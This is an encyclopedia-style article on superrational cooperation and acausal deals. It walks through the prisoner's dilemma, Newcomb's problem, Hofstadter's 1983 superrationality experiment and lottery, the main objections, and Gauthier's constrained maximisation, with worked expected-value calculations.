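# Superrational Cooperation and Acausal Deals in Decision Theory and Ethics

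## The one-shot prisoner's dilemma and promises that nobody can enforce

Superrational cooperation is a proposed form of cooperation between agents who cannot hold each other to an agreement. Each cooperates because it expects the other to reason similarly and make the same choice. An acausal deal extends this idea to agents who never meet or communicate. Each does something the other wants because it predicts that the other will do the same. The subject belongs to both decision theory, which studies how a single agent should choose, and game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what other agents choose. Philosophers have argued over it since the 1970s. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter named superrationality, and later writers have asked whether acausal deals could hold between strangers in distant parts of the universe or provide a foundation for ethics.

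The idea is controversial because it conflicts with the textbook account of when a rational agent should cooperate. Most of the dispute is about two puzzles, the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem.

### The dilemma

In the usual story, the police hold two accomplices in separate cells, and a prosecutor makes each the same offer. If one confesses while the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can get only token sentences on a firearms charge.

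The prison is decoration. What matters is the pattern of payoffs. Each player has one move that helps the other player (here, silence) and one that helps only the player who makes it (confession). Game theorists call the first cooperating and the second defecting. In points, with yours first in each cell:

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
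| **You defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The points stand for whatever a player cares about, so the dilemma does not depend on selfishness. Two people devoted to rival charities can face it too.

If the other player cooperates, you earn 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, you earn 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting earns more in either case, so game theorists say that it strictly dominates cooperating. This argument requires you to know your own payoffs but nothing about the other player.

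The same reasoning applies to the other player, so two players who follow it get 1 point each. That outcome is a Nash equilibrium because neither player can gain by changing only their own move: switching to cooperation would take that player from 1 point to 0. Mutual defection is also the game's only equilibrium, because in every other outcome a player who cooperated could gain by defecting. If both cooperate, either can go from 3 points to 5 by defecting, and if only one cooperates, that player can go from 0 to 1.

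Yet both players would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off, and here it gives each player 2 more points. But it requires both players to cooperate, and they choose separately.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) illustrates the same structure with a trade. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one. Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Both would rather have two caps than one. Each must decide whether to hand over their cap or keep it. Each does better by keeping it, whatever the other does, though both would gain from the swap. Any exchange in which neither side can make the other deliver is a prisoner's dilemma.

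The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked on military strategy at the RAND Corporation, usually get the credit for discovering the prisoner's dilemma. In 1950 they had two colleagues play it a hundred times, and the colleagues did not defect in every round. Flood and Dresher thought the game was a counterexample to the view that Nash equilibria are the natural solutions of games. John Nash read a draft and replied that behaviour over a hundred rounds does not show that defection would be irrational in a single round.

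### What enforcement does

Nash's point matters because most of the cooperation we see happens under some kind of enforcement, and enforcement changes the game. A contract is the simplest case. Suppose a court will take 3 points from anyone who defects. Defecting against a cooperator now earns 2 points, less than the 3 for cooperating, and defecting against a defector earns minus 2, less than the 0 for cooperating. Cooperation is now the dominant move, as it would be with any fine above 2 points. Reputation works the same way, except that the neighbours impose the penalty, as when a trader cheats one customer and loses several others.

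Repetition can replace the court. Suppose that after each round there is some probability that the same two players will meet again (game theorists call this the shadow of the future). One of them plays tit for tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move. The second player could cooperate throughout, for 3 points a round, or defect throughout, for 5 points in the first round and 1 in every later round. The second player could also alternate between defecting and cooperating, for 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. If the chance of another round is always 90%, the expected totals are 30 points for steady cooperation, 14 for steady defection and about 26 for alternating. If the chance is only 50%, alternating earns the most, with 6.7 points against 6 for each of the other two. When the chance is at least two-thirds, no strategy does better against tit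 for tat than cooperating every time.

Tit for tat owes its fame to the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who in the early 1980s invited experts to submit computer programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. It won the first tournament and then a second, whose sixty-three entrants had all seen the results of the first. It has done less well since, finishing fourteenth out of fifty in the closest rerun, about twenty years later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that success depends on which other strategies are present. Repetition does not guarantee cooperation either, since two players who always defect are also in equilibrium.

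Repetition also stops helping, at least in theory, when both players know which round is the last. Both defect in that round because there are no later rounds to influence. Since the last round's outcome is already settled, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Real players seldom defect like this until the final few rounds.

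In the eighteenth century, David Hume gave a simple example of how cooperation fails when promises can't be enforced. Two farmers have corn that ripens a day apart, and each needs the other's help to harvest it. Neither feels any kindness for the other. The farmer whose corn ripens second would have to help first, and expects no help in return: "I shou'd in vain depend upon your gratitude". Using the points in the table, a farmer who has already received help gets 5 by staying at home and 3 by returning the favour. The neighbour foresees this and stays at home too, since helping without being helped gives 0 and not helping gives 1, so both lose their harvests.

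A promise would not have saved them, because it doesn't change the payoffs in the table. When the promise falls due, the farmer still compares 5 with 3. Promises work between people who would feel bad about breaking them or would suffer for it later, but in those cases the table shows the wrong payoffs.

The usual supports for cooperation can all be missing. If the game happens only once, the players cannot reward or punish each other in a later round. If it happens in private, no court can fine a defector and no onlooker can spread the news. If the players have no contact, they cannot exchange promises or look for signs of honesty in each other. Without these supports, each player can rely only on what they can work out about how the other thinks.

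### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised a puzzle that isolates the value of this kind of knowledge, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. You face two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor with an excellent record has already guessed what you will do. It put the million in the opaque box if it guessed that you would take only that box, and left the box empty if it guessed that you would take both. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), which proposes a rival to the two standard theories of choice, sets the predictor's record at 99%.

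The two standard theories give different answers about what to do. Both compare expected values, which are averages of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities, but they use different probabilities.

Evidential decision theory is the rule to choose the act that, once you learn you have done it, leads you to expect the best outcome. If you learn that you have taken one box, you should be 99% confident that it is full. If you learn that you have taken both, you should be 99% confident that the opaque box is empty. So the sums are:

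- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

Evidential decision theory recommends taking one box, and would do so even if the predictor were much less accurate. With these sums of money, taking one box has the higher expected payoff whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

Causal decision theory is the rule to choose the act with the best effects. The predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, and your choice can't change that, so you have to use the same probability that the box is full when you evaluate each option. If that probability is one half, taking one box is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000. The gap is $1,000 at any other probability too, so taking both boxes is the dominant act, just as defecting was.

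The two sides agree on every fact of the case, including that people who take one box usually leave with a million dollars and people who take both usually leave with a thousand. Causal decision theorists answer that the set-up rewards irrationality, and that someone who took one box and found it full would still have been $1,000 richer with both. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this answer because the predictor considers only what you will decide, not how you reach the decision, so the prize is open to anyone who will predictably take one box.

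Causal decision theorists partly agree with one-boxers. A causal decision theorist who learned of the problem before the prediction would sign a binding commitment to take one box, because signing would cause the predictor to fill it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* also allows that it may be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, even though the act itself remains irrational when the time comes to choose. Hume's farmer is in the same position, since he benefits from being someone who will keep his promise but, on causal grounds, is never better off keeping it.

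Evidential decision theory has its own problem case, from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. In it, smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion in the arteries causes both cancer and a love of smoking. Someone who enjoys smoking must decide whether to smoke. Smoking would be evidence of the lesion, so the simple form of the theory recommends abstaining. But abstaining would not prevent cancer, and most people find the advice absurd. Some more elaborate versions of the theory permit smoking here, but they also recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which gives up the result that made the theory attractive.

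Kment says in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* that each theory gets some cases wrong and that a new account is needed. Opinion on Newcomb's problem remains split. Nozick, quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Newcomb's Problem*, found that nearly everyone he asked thought the answer was obvious, but that they divided almost evenly over what it was. Among philosophers in the *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 31% favoured one box and 39% favoured two. The 48 decision theorists in the sample were much less divided, with 21% favouring one box and 73% favouring two.

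### What "acausal" means

A link between two choices is acausal when neither choice causes the other, but learning one changes what you should expect of the other. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Someone who sees one display 7336 for 6288 + 1048 can be fairly sure the other will give the same answer to the same sum, though no signal passes between them.

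Both calculators have ordinary causes, and so do both choices, so "acausal" does not mean "uncaused". No influence runs backwards in time either. In Newcomb's problem, the million is either in the box or not before you choose, and a camera inside the box would record no change at the moment you choose. Your decision is evidence about what the predictor did earlier, as a wet pavement is evidence of earlier rain. A causal decision theorist can accept all of this and still deny that such a link ever gives you a reason to act.

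Evidential and causal decision theory disagree about the prisoner's dilemma when the players are similar enough. Suppose that you and the other player are psychological twins in separate rooms, and that you expect your moves to match 99% of the time. On the evidential calculation, cooperating is worth 0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 0 = 2.97 points, and defecting is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 5 = 1.04. On the causal calculation, the other player's move has some fixed probability that your move cannot change, and defecting is worth between 1 and 2 points more whatever that probability is. David Lewis argued in 1979 that this is a Newcomb problem, with the twin in place of the predictor. But the resemblance has to be closer than in Newcomb's version, because with the payoffs in the table, the evidential calculation favors cooperating only if the moves match more than five times in seven, or about 71% of the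 time.

Courts and tit for tat work because defection causes a fine or retaliation. Two strangers who play once, in private and without contact, face no such penalty. At most, their choices are linked acausally, and only if they think enough alike. Can what each knows about the other's likely reasoning replace enforcement?

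## 1977 to 1983: similar reasoners and Hofstadter's superrationality

The earliest argument that similar reasoning can replace enforcement is that if the other player is as rational as you are and faces the same choice, they will reach the same conclusion as you. So you can ignore the two outcomes in which only one of you cooperates. That leaves mutual cooperation, at 3 points each, and mutual defection, at 1 point each, so you should cooperate.

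This is usually known as the symmetry argument. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Howard, 1988) traces it to a 1966 book by the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, who did not press it strongly and later supported a different solution. The philosopher Lawrence Davis took it more seriously in a 1977 article. According to *Common Knowledge and Davis's Argument from Symmetry in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995), Davis wanted to show that under certain conditions reason prescribes cooperation even in a dilemma played only once. Even a player who cares only about their own points is supposed to see that cooperating will earn more of them.

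### Lewis: the dilemma as a Newcomb problem

Davis's argument resembles the case for taking one box in Newcomb's problem, and several writers had noticed that the two puzzles were related. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, claimed that they are the same puzzle. In his version of the dilemma, which uses Newcomb's sums of money, you and your partner sit apart, and each of you can take or leave a transparent box containing $1,000. Each of you receives $1,000,000 if the other leaves the $1,000. Taking the $1,000 is defecting. It makes you $1,000 richer whatever your partner does, but you would both prefer that you both leave the money than that you both take it.

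In the prisoner's dilemma, your partner's choice decides whether you get the million, while in Newcomb's problem a prediction of your own choice does. You can't affect either one. Lewis connects the two problems in steps. The prediction need not come before your choice, as long as your choice has no effect on it. Nobody even has to make a prediction, as long as the million depends on some process whose outcome could justify one. The obvious process is simulation, in which someone builds a replica of you, puts it in your situation and sees what it does. The most readily available replica of you, though usually a poor one, is another person in the same situation, such as your partner.

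Evidential decision theory recommends leaving the thousand even if the replica is barely more reliable than a coin toss. Lewis averages the probability that the replica matches you if you take the thousand and the probability that it matches you if you leave it. The theory's condition is that this average exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the thousand divided by the million. With these sums the threshold is 50.05%, the same as for Newcomb's predictor.

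Lewis would have taken the thousand, however alike the partners were and however certain they were of choosing alike, because taking it does not affect whether he himself gets the million. But he thought people should treat the two problems consistently. Anyone who cooperates because cooperators with like-minded partners tend to do well should also take one box, and anyone who takes both boxes should defect against a twin. Lewis also used the equivalence to answer people who dismiss Newcomb's problem as too bizarre to learn from, since prisoner's dilemmas are, he wrote, "deplorably common in real life".

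The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names Susan Hurley and José Luis Bermúdez as thinking that the puzzles differ significantly. Hurley thinks cooperation in the dilemma appeals to us because two players with a common interest can achieve something together, whereas Newcomb's predictor has no interest in common with the person choosing. That may well explain why people cooperate, but it doesn't affect Lewis's comparison of the expected values. Bermúdez objects that players who are sure of mirroring each other no longer regard all four outcomes as possible, and so are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. This counts against the case of perfect replicas but is less of a problem for Lewis's general claim, because a partner who matches you 51% of the time leaves all four outcomes possible. Lewis concedes that if the partners are too unlike, or likely to choose at random, both theories recommend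 taking the thousand and the puzzle disappears.

### Hofstadter's argument

The symmetry argument reached a wide readership in June 1983 through Hofstadter's *Scientific American* column, later reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter 1985) with a sequel and some second thoughts. Hofstadter had sent the same letter to twenty friends, asking each to reply with C for cooperate or D for defect. Each player's single move would count against all nineteen others. The magazine would pay in dollars, at the rates in the table of points above. If everyone cooperated, each player would earn 19 × $3 = $57. If everyone defected, each would earn $19. A lone defector would earn $95. Hofstadter told the players to earn as much as they could for themselves, regardless of whether others earned more, and not to consult anyone.

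Hofstadter argues that they should all have cooperated:

1. The players face the same problem and decide by reasoning alone.
2. If reasoning dictates an answer, everyone who reasons correctly will reach it. A schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13.
3. So either all rational players choose C or all rational players choose D.
4. Each player earns $57 if everyone chooses C and $19 if everyone chooses D.
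5. Each player prefers $57, so the rational choice is C.

Hofstadter spends much of the column defending the third step against the suspicion that it relies on magic. He admits that "If I choose C, then everyone will choose C" sounds like voodoo, and blames the word "choose". Children work out the answer to a division problem rather than choosing it. If you were one of them and corrected your answer from 49 to 39, you would then expect to find 39 on the other children's papers. Your correction would change your expectation, but not the digits on their papers. Hofstadter thinks the same is true of the dilemma, even when the other players' answers are already in sealed envelopes on your desk. *Hofstadter's Superrationality*, a later commentary, identifies this contrast between choosing and reasoning as the core of timeless decision theory, a forerunner of the theory that Yudkowsky and Soares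 proposed in 2017.

Each player must be rational, rely on the others to be rational, rely on them to rely on everyone else, and so on without end. Hofstadter calls a group of such reasoners superrational. He says nobody has to think through the endless chain, because recognising that the situation is symmetric is enough. Each player then only has to ask which choice would be better if everyone made it.

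The shared answer could also be to randomise. If two players each cooperate with probability p, each can expect 1 + 3p − p² points. This is highest at p = 1, so certain cooperation is best. But that result depends on the payoffs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its discussion of mixed strategies. If a lone defector earned 10 points instead of 5, two players who each cooperated with probability 2/3 could each expect about 3.7 points, more than the 3 they would get from always cooperating.

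### Being rational and being alike

Hofstadter gives two analogies for the agreement between players, and they support different premises. In the first, the children agree on the division problem because it has a correct answer, whether or not they are alike in other ways. In the second, a county in New Hampshire and one in California vote alike in election after election. There is no correct answer for the voters to agree on, but similar pressures act on similar people, so the two counties vote in similar proportions, though neither is unanimous.

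*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017), a paper on cooperation with distant strangers, separates the premises by describing two versions of the game. In one, the organiser tells the players that they are all highly rational. In the other, the players learn that they think in similar ways about strange problems like this one. Either statement could be true without the other. Davis considered partners who are alike because both are rational, but Lewis had already pointed out that partners can also be alike because they are prone to the same kinds of irrationality. And two rational people can differ when reason leaves a question open, such as which of two equally good restaurants to pick.

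To use the premise about rationality, you have to show that reason determines which choice to make in the dilemma. The premise about similarity instead requires evidence about the other player, and it can hold to any degree.

### How alike is alike enough

Call the probability that the other player cooperates *a* if you cooperate and *b* if you defect. With the payoffs in the standard table, your expected points are:

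- Cooperating: 3a
- Defecting: 5b + 1(1 − b) = 1 + 4b

On the evidential calculation, cooperation pays when 3a is greater than 1 + 4b.

Suppose first that the other player makes the same choice as you with probability p, whichever choice you make. Then a = p and b = 1 − p, and cooperating has the higher expected payoff when 3p > 5 − 4p. The threshold is therefore 5/7, or about 71%, the same as for the psychological twins. Collins (2022), in *The Prisoner’s Dilemma Paradox*, gets the same fraction from a table of prison sentences: one year each if both stay silent, five each if both confess, and ten for a prisoner who stays silent alone. The match is a coincidence, since by Collins's general formula, cutting the ten years to six would lower the threshold to 60%.

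Now suppose the other player reasons as you do with probability s, and so makes the same choice, but otherwise defects. Then a = s and b = 0, and s only has to exceed 1/3 for cooperation to have the higher expected payoff.

The thresholds differ because a matching probability also counts matches that happen by luck. Someone who doesn't share your reasoning may still make your choice, and how often that happens depends on what such people do:

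| A player who does not share your reasoning | a | b | Cooperation pays when s exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| always defects | s | 0 | 1/3 |
| tosses a coin | (1 + s)/2 | (1 − s)/2 | 3/7 |
| always cooperates | 1 | 1 − s | 1/2 |

The coin-tossing case is the same as the 5/7 rule, because a player who shares your reasoning three times in seven and tosses a coin the other four matches you five times in seven on average. The threshold for s rises as the other player becomes more cooperative, because cooperating loses you 1 point against a defector but 2 against a cooperator.

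In every row, a − b equals s. This difference measures how much your choice changes your estimate of the other player's choice, and if it is zero, the argument gives you no reason to cooperate. A high chance that the other player will match your cooperation is not enough. Suppose that 90% of people cooperate whatever you do. If you cooperate, the other player probably will too, but a and b are both 0.9, so you can expect 2.7 points from cooperating and 4.6 from defecting. In Lewis's version of the dilemma, where defecting always gains $1,000, only the difference matters, and cooperating has the higher expected payoff whenever it exceeds one in a thousand.

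Suppose you have no idea what share of people like you would cooperate, so you treat every share from 0% to 100% as equally likely. By Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for learning from a sample, your own cooperation should raise your estimate of that share from 1/2 to 2/3, and your own defection should lower it to 1/3. With the payoffs in the standard table, defecting is still slightly better, with an expected 2.33 points against 2 for cooperating. If you already knew the choices of seven other people, two of whom cooperated, your estimate would be 40% after cooperating and 30% after defecting. The more you already know about others, the less your own choice changes your estimate. Oesterheld gives this as the reason why we can rarely decide what to do in practice from superrationality alone.

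### The twenty replies

Of Hofstadter's twenty friends, fourteen defected and six cooperated. Each defector earned 6 × $5 + 13 × $1 = $43, and each cooperator earned 5 × $3 = $15.

Many of the defectors used the dominance argument. David Policansky compared the game to pressing one of two buttons when you know only that one of them pays more. Robert Axelrod, whose tournament results had supported cooperation in repeated games, saw no reason to cooperate in a single round. Sidney Nagel lost sleep over the decision and wanted to cooperate, but could not justify it because his choice would not affect the others' choices. Martin Gardner, who wrote about mathematical puzzles, thought of Newcomb's problem and defected with a sigh.

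Hofstadter was only a little happier with the cooperators, because he thought they had cooperated for the wrong reasons. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather be the dupe who buys the Brooklyn Bridge than the swindler who sells it. Charles Brenner did not want to go on record in an international journal as a defector, and Chris Morgan tossed a coin.

Scott Buresh came closest to Hofstadter's way of thinking. He assumed that he was typical, noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, and correctly inferred that six or seven of the twenty would cooperate. But he then calculated that defecting would pay about three times as much as cooperating in such a group, and defected. Hofstadter replies that this kind of calculation always favours defection, however many cooperators you assume, because it treats that number as independent of your own decision. Buresh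 had used his own mind as a model of the others' minds to predict their choices, but he didn't apply that model to his final decision.

The result counts against the idea that reason alone leads clever people to a single answer. Two of the twenty players picked at random had only a 56% chance of having made the same choice. Even a married couple, Dorothy and Peter Denning, split, with Dorothy defecting. But the letter did not fully set up the conditions the argument needs. It described the players as about equally bright, but Hofstadter later wished he had added a paragraph saying that they were all very rational, should disregard guilt and morality, and were all being told the same thing. The game tested what bright people do when they receive a puzzling letter, not whether players who know they think alike would cooperate. Experimenters began to approach that second question more carefully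 in the 1990s.

### The telegram puzzle and the lottery

Hofstadter's column opens with a puzzle in which everyone loses if everyone does the same thing. An oil trillionaire writes to twenty leading thinkers, offering a billion dollars to anyone who replies by telegram within 48 hours. If two or more reply, nobody gets anything. The thinkers don't know who the others are, may not try to find out, and must not share the prize. If they all reason alike and all send a telegram, they get nothing, and they also get nothing if they all stay silent.

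The solution is for the players to all follow the same procedure rather than all take the same action. Each rolls a twenty-sided die and sends a telegram only if one particular face comes up. If each player sends with probability p, the chance of exactly one telegram is 20p(1 − p)¹⁹, which is greatest at p = 1/20. That maximum is about 38%, compared with 27% at p = 1/10 and 31% at p = 1/40. Each player then has a nearly 2% chance of winning the billion.

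A player whose roll comes up wrong still has a reason to send a telegram, because staying silent guarantees that they win nothing. Hofstadter replies that a player who would send one after a bad roll never really decided to abide by the die. For anyone who doubts their willpower, he imagines a button that rolls the die and acts on the result at once, though he thinks superrational players wouldn't need it. They are in much the same position as Hume's farmer, who benefits from being someone who keeps his word but has to keep it when he would gain by breaking it.

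Hofstadter ended the column with a real lottery. The prize was $1,000,000 divided by the total number of entries, and anyone could enter as many times as they liked by writing their number of entries on a single postcard. He guessed that about 10,000 people had read the column carefully. If each of them had rolled a die with about 6,667 faces and sent one entry when a particular face came up, the magazine would probably have received one or two postcards. The expected prize would have been nearly $520,000, allowing for a 22% chance that nobody entered.

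More than 2,000 postcards arrived. Of these, 1,133 asked for a single entry, 33 asked for a million, and 14 asked for a googolplex, which is 1 followed by a googol (10^100) zeros. Some readers defined numbers so large that Hofstadter doubted whether anyone could tell which was the largest. The prize was effectively zero. He had expected this, which was one reason he was so sure that the magazine's money was safe. Many of those who sent a single entry congratulated themselves on cooperating, but the 1,133 single entries alone would have cut the prize to less than $900.

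The lottery is poor evidence of how many readers were superrational, because anyone who followed the recipe almost certainly sent nothing. A few wrote in to say that they had rolled the die and lost. The lottery does show that the method fails badly when anyone can join, since one person submitting a googolplex entries was enough to ruin it for everybody.

Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf, a logician, invented a game that is fragile in the same way. Each of twenty former classmates can press a button and receive $100 for certain. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but if anybody does, those who refrained get nothing. Here you gain nothing by betraying the others, so refraining is best for you as long as everyone else refrains. Hofstadter thought it obvious that nobody should press. Wolf said he would press even if the others were all logicians. Refraining has the higher expected payoff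 only if there is more than a 10% chance that all nineteen others refrain, which means that each of them must be about 89% likely to refrain. Thinking alike can also spread distrust as easily as trust, because if you notice yourself wavering, you have to suppose that people like you are wavering too, which is a reason to waver more. Hofstadter calls this "reverberant doubt".

### Objections and replies

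Hofstadter's critics still make the oldest objection, the dominance argument. Collins says that a decision to cooperate is unstable. Once a prisoner concludes that both will stay silent, switching to confession would save them a year in prison. The other prisoner's choice does not depend on theirs, so they should switch. On this view, a threshold such as 71% is mistaken because it treats one prisoner's decision as conditional on the other's when the two are separate events.

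Hofstadter would reply that the other player can think of the same switch. If good reasoning leads you to switch from C to D at the last moment, it leads the other player to switch too, and you both end up with less. He compares this to wishing that a friend with exactly your taste in music would go to the second-best concert in town and tell you about it. You would value her report more the closer her taste is to yours, but she would also be less likely to go. In Oesterheld's example, the nineteen other players are all exact copies of you, deciding in identical surroundings. Defecting is still the dominant choice, but the argument for it is much less attractive.

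This does not refute causal decision theory. Lewis would have defected against an exact copy, and so would the logician Raymond Smullyan, who told Hofstadter that he would defect against his twin or his clone, though he wavered about his mirror image. In *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bonanno traces the disagreement to the player's beliefs. If a rational choice is the best one given the player's preferences and beliefs, then a player who believes "if I cooperate, so will the other, and if I defect, so will the other" is rational to cooperate. A critic therefore has to find fault with the belief. Some argue that because the players choose independently, a player who imagines making a different move must keep the same beliefs about the other's move. Bonanno points out that this is an additional assumption, which the usual principles for revising beliefs coherently don't require.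 The two decision theories disagree, more or less, about whether to accept it.

The game theorist Ken Binmore calls the symmetry argument the "fallacy of the twins". He grants that two rational players with the same problem will make the same choice, but he says this only predicts what they will do and doesn't limit what they can do. To find the rational choice, a player has to compare all the available choices, including any that would differ from the other player's. The symmetry argument leaves out of this comparison the two outcomes in which the players choose differently. If the players could not differ, as when a shared gene fixes the behaviour of identical twins, there would in effect be only one player, and the game would not be a prisoner's dilemma.

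Howard considers a similar worry, that two players running the same computer program may really be one individual. He answers that they may share only the part of the program that deals with the dilemma and differ in everything else, so they remain separate individuals, like real twins. Two such players also have separate payoffs. A further reply applies to players who are only partly alike. If their probability of matching is 80%, the evidential calculation gives all four outcomes some probability and still favors cooperation. Binmore's charge is therefore strongest against the version of the argument that starts from perfect rationality and allows no outcome except agreement. He needs the causal decision theorist's claim that a mere correlation is no reason to act if he is to answer the version with probabilities.

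A more serious difficulty for Hofstadter is that common rationality does not show which choice is rational, because mutual defection is just as symmetric as mutual cooperation. Suppose defection is rational. Then all rational players defect, and each correctly predicts that the others will. If one of them cooperated, that would be a lapse from rationality and no reason to expect the same lapse from the rest. So "if I choose C, everyone will" is true only if C is already the rational choice, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

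Hofstadter came close to admitting this. In the column he says that the agreement among players holds whether they play C or D, and calls it "self-reinforcing". In a postscript he compares his faith in the argument to a belief that the sentence "This sentence is true" must be true, when you could just as consistently call it false. He suggests that the rationality of cooperating may be like the parallel postulate in geometry, an axiom that you can add or leave out. If so, logic does not force people to adopt it. He guesses that civilisations which adopt it will outlast those that don't, which would be a good reason to hope that people do.

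*Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a more recent defence of the symmetry argument, concedes that a game with perfectly rational players may have no answer. It assumes instead that the players have great but limited powers of reasoning, and argues that they can still rule out one cooperating while the other defects. But limited reasoners can make different mistakes, so this argument also depends on how alike the players are.

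The premise about similarity avoids the circle because you don't need to know in advance what reason requires. When you reach your own decision, you learn something about how people who deliberate like you tend to decide. You learn enough only if you and the other player are in fact similar enough, and strangers often aren't. Howard avoids the circle differently. Game theorists assume that players know each other to be rational but haven't settled what "rational" means, so he replaces that assumption with one that is easier to state, namely that each player knows the other's decision procedure.

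## 1984 to 2004: agents whose dispositions or programs can be read

Players don't have to rely on being alike if each can see how the other will decide. In Howard's proposal, each player knows the other's decision procedure. In the philosopher David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986), people can tell, at least roughly, what kind of partner they are dealing with. If others can read your character and respond to it, you have a reason to become someone they will cooperate with. Causal decision theorists can accept this reason because your disposition here affects what the other player does.

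### Gauthier's question

Gauthier wanted to answer people who ask why they should be moral and accept only reasons based on what they already value. Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, divides Gauthier's answer into two parts. The first is that morality requires you to do what you would agree to do in a rational bargain with others, given perfect information and a rational starting position. This makes Gauthier a contractarian, someone who thinks moral rules get their authority from an agreement that rational people would make. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contractarians doubt that morality can rest on divine will or on an ideal of human nature.

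The second part concerns why anyone would keep to the bargain. Gauthier sees moral rules as having the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, in which following the rules is cooperating and breaking them is defecting. Kuhn (2016), in *Gauthier and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, finds that the dilemma's role in Gauthier's work changed. In the early essay "Morality and Advantage" it was a model of morality's seemingly contradictory properties, and by 1986 it was a problem for the claim that moral behaviour is rational for each individual. Thomas Hobbes addressed the same problem in the seventeenth century by calling for a sovereign to enforce the peace, whereas Gauthier tried to solve it without one.

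Even if he succeeds, there is a gap between the two parts. We could have a reason to keep agreements with people who will keep theirs without having a reason to keep an agreement we would have made in a situation we were never in.

### Two kinds of maximiser

Gauthier distinguishes two kinds of people. Straightforward maximisers always choose the action with the highest expected payoff for themselves, so they keep a promise only when doing so is in their interest. Constrained maximisers estimate how likely the other player is to cooperate, work out what they could then expect from cooperating, and compare this with what they would get if nobody cooperated.

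Suppose the other player will cooperate with probability x. With the standard points, cooperating is worth 3x and universal defection is worth 1, so a constrained maximiser cooperates when x is above 1/3. A straightforward maximiser compares 3x with 1 + 4x, the value of defecting, and never cooperates because 1 + 4x is always larger. Constrained maximisers are not easy to exploit, because they defect against anyone they expect to defect.

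Gauthier considers which kind of person it would be better to become, given the choice before meeting anyone. He first supposes that people are transparent, meaning everyone can see everyone else's disposition. A straightforward maximiser then gets 1 point from every encounter, because nobody will cooperate with them. A constrained maximiser gets 3 points from others of the same kind and 1 point from everyone else. If constrained maximisers make up a share r of the population, that averages 1 + 2r, which is more than 1 whenever r is above zero. So a person who cares only about their own points should become a constrained maximiser.

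### How readable people have to be

Gauthier calls people translucent rather than fully transparent, because we often judge each other correctly but not always. His condition for translucent people is easiest to derive if we rescale the payoffs so that exploiting someone is worth 1 and being exploited 0. Mutual cooperation is then worth u1 and mutual defection u2, where u1 > u2. Let p be the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate, and q the chance that a straightforward maximiser exploits a constrained one when they meet. In every other case both players defect.

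- A constrained maximiser starts from u2, gains u1 − u2 when they meet and recognise their own kind, and loses u2 when a straightforward maximiser exploits them. They can expect u2 + rp(u1 − u2) − (1 − r)qu2.
- A straightforward maximiser also starts from u2 and gains 1 − u2 from each successful exploitation. They can expect u2 + rq(1 − u2).

Constraint pays when the first sum is larger. Taking u2 from both and dividing by rq(u1 − u2) gives:

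p/q > (1 − u2)/(u1 − u2) + (1 − r)u2/(r(u1 − u2))

The first term on the right compares the gain from exploiting someone with the gain from cooperating. The second term reflects constrained maximisers' losses to exploiters and grows as constrained maximisers become rarer.

If u1 = 2/3, u2 = 1/3 and the population is evenly split, the first term is 2 and the second is 1, so constrained maximisers must be more than three times as likely to recognise each other as to be exploited. When p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, constrained maximisers can expect 0.43 and straightforward maximisers 0.40. If q rises to 0.4, constrained maximisers can expect only 0.40, while straightforward maximisers can expect 0.47.

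The required ratio rises sharply as constrained maximisers become rarer. With the same payoffs, it is 11 when they make up a tenth of the population, and it stays above 2 even when they make up nearly all of it. Cooperation among translucent people is therefore hard to start. The first few constrained maximisers need to be very good at recognising each other, because they seldom meet.

The derivation assumes that two constrained maximisers who fail to recognise each other both defect, but one might recognise the other without being recognised, and cooperate alone. In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen (1994) extends the argument to allow for this accidental exploitation but still finds it defective, because it arguably holds only for a single rational person joining a population that simply follows rules.

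Mintoff argues that Gauthier's players don't take each other's moves as given when they choose whether to cooperate, but do take the share r as given when they choose a disposition. If everyone is choosing a disposition at once, nobody can take r as given. Gauthier calls the choice among dispositions a "heuristic device" for expressing the requirement that a rational disposition be the most advantageous one. But whether a disposition is advantageous also depends on what dispositions other people have, so the difficulty remains.

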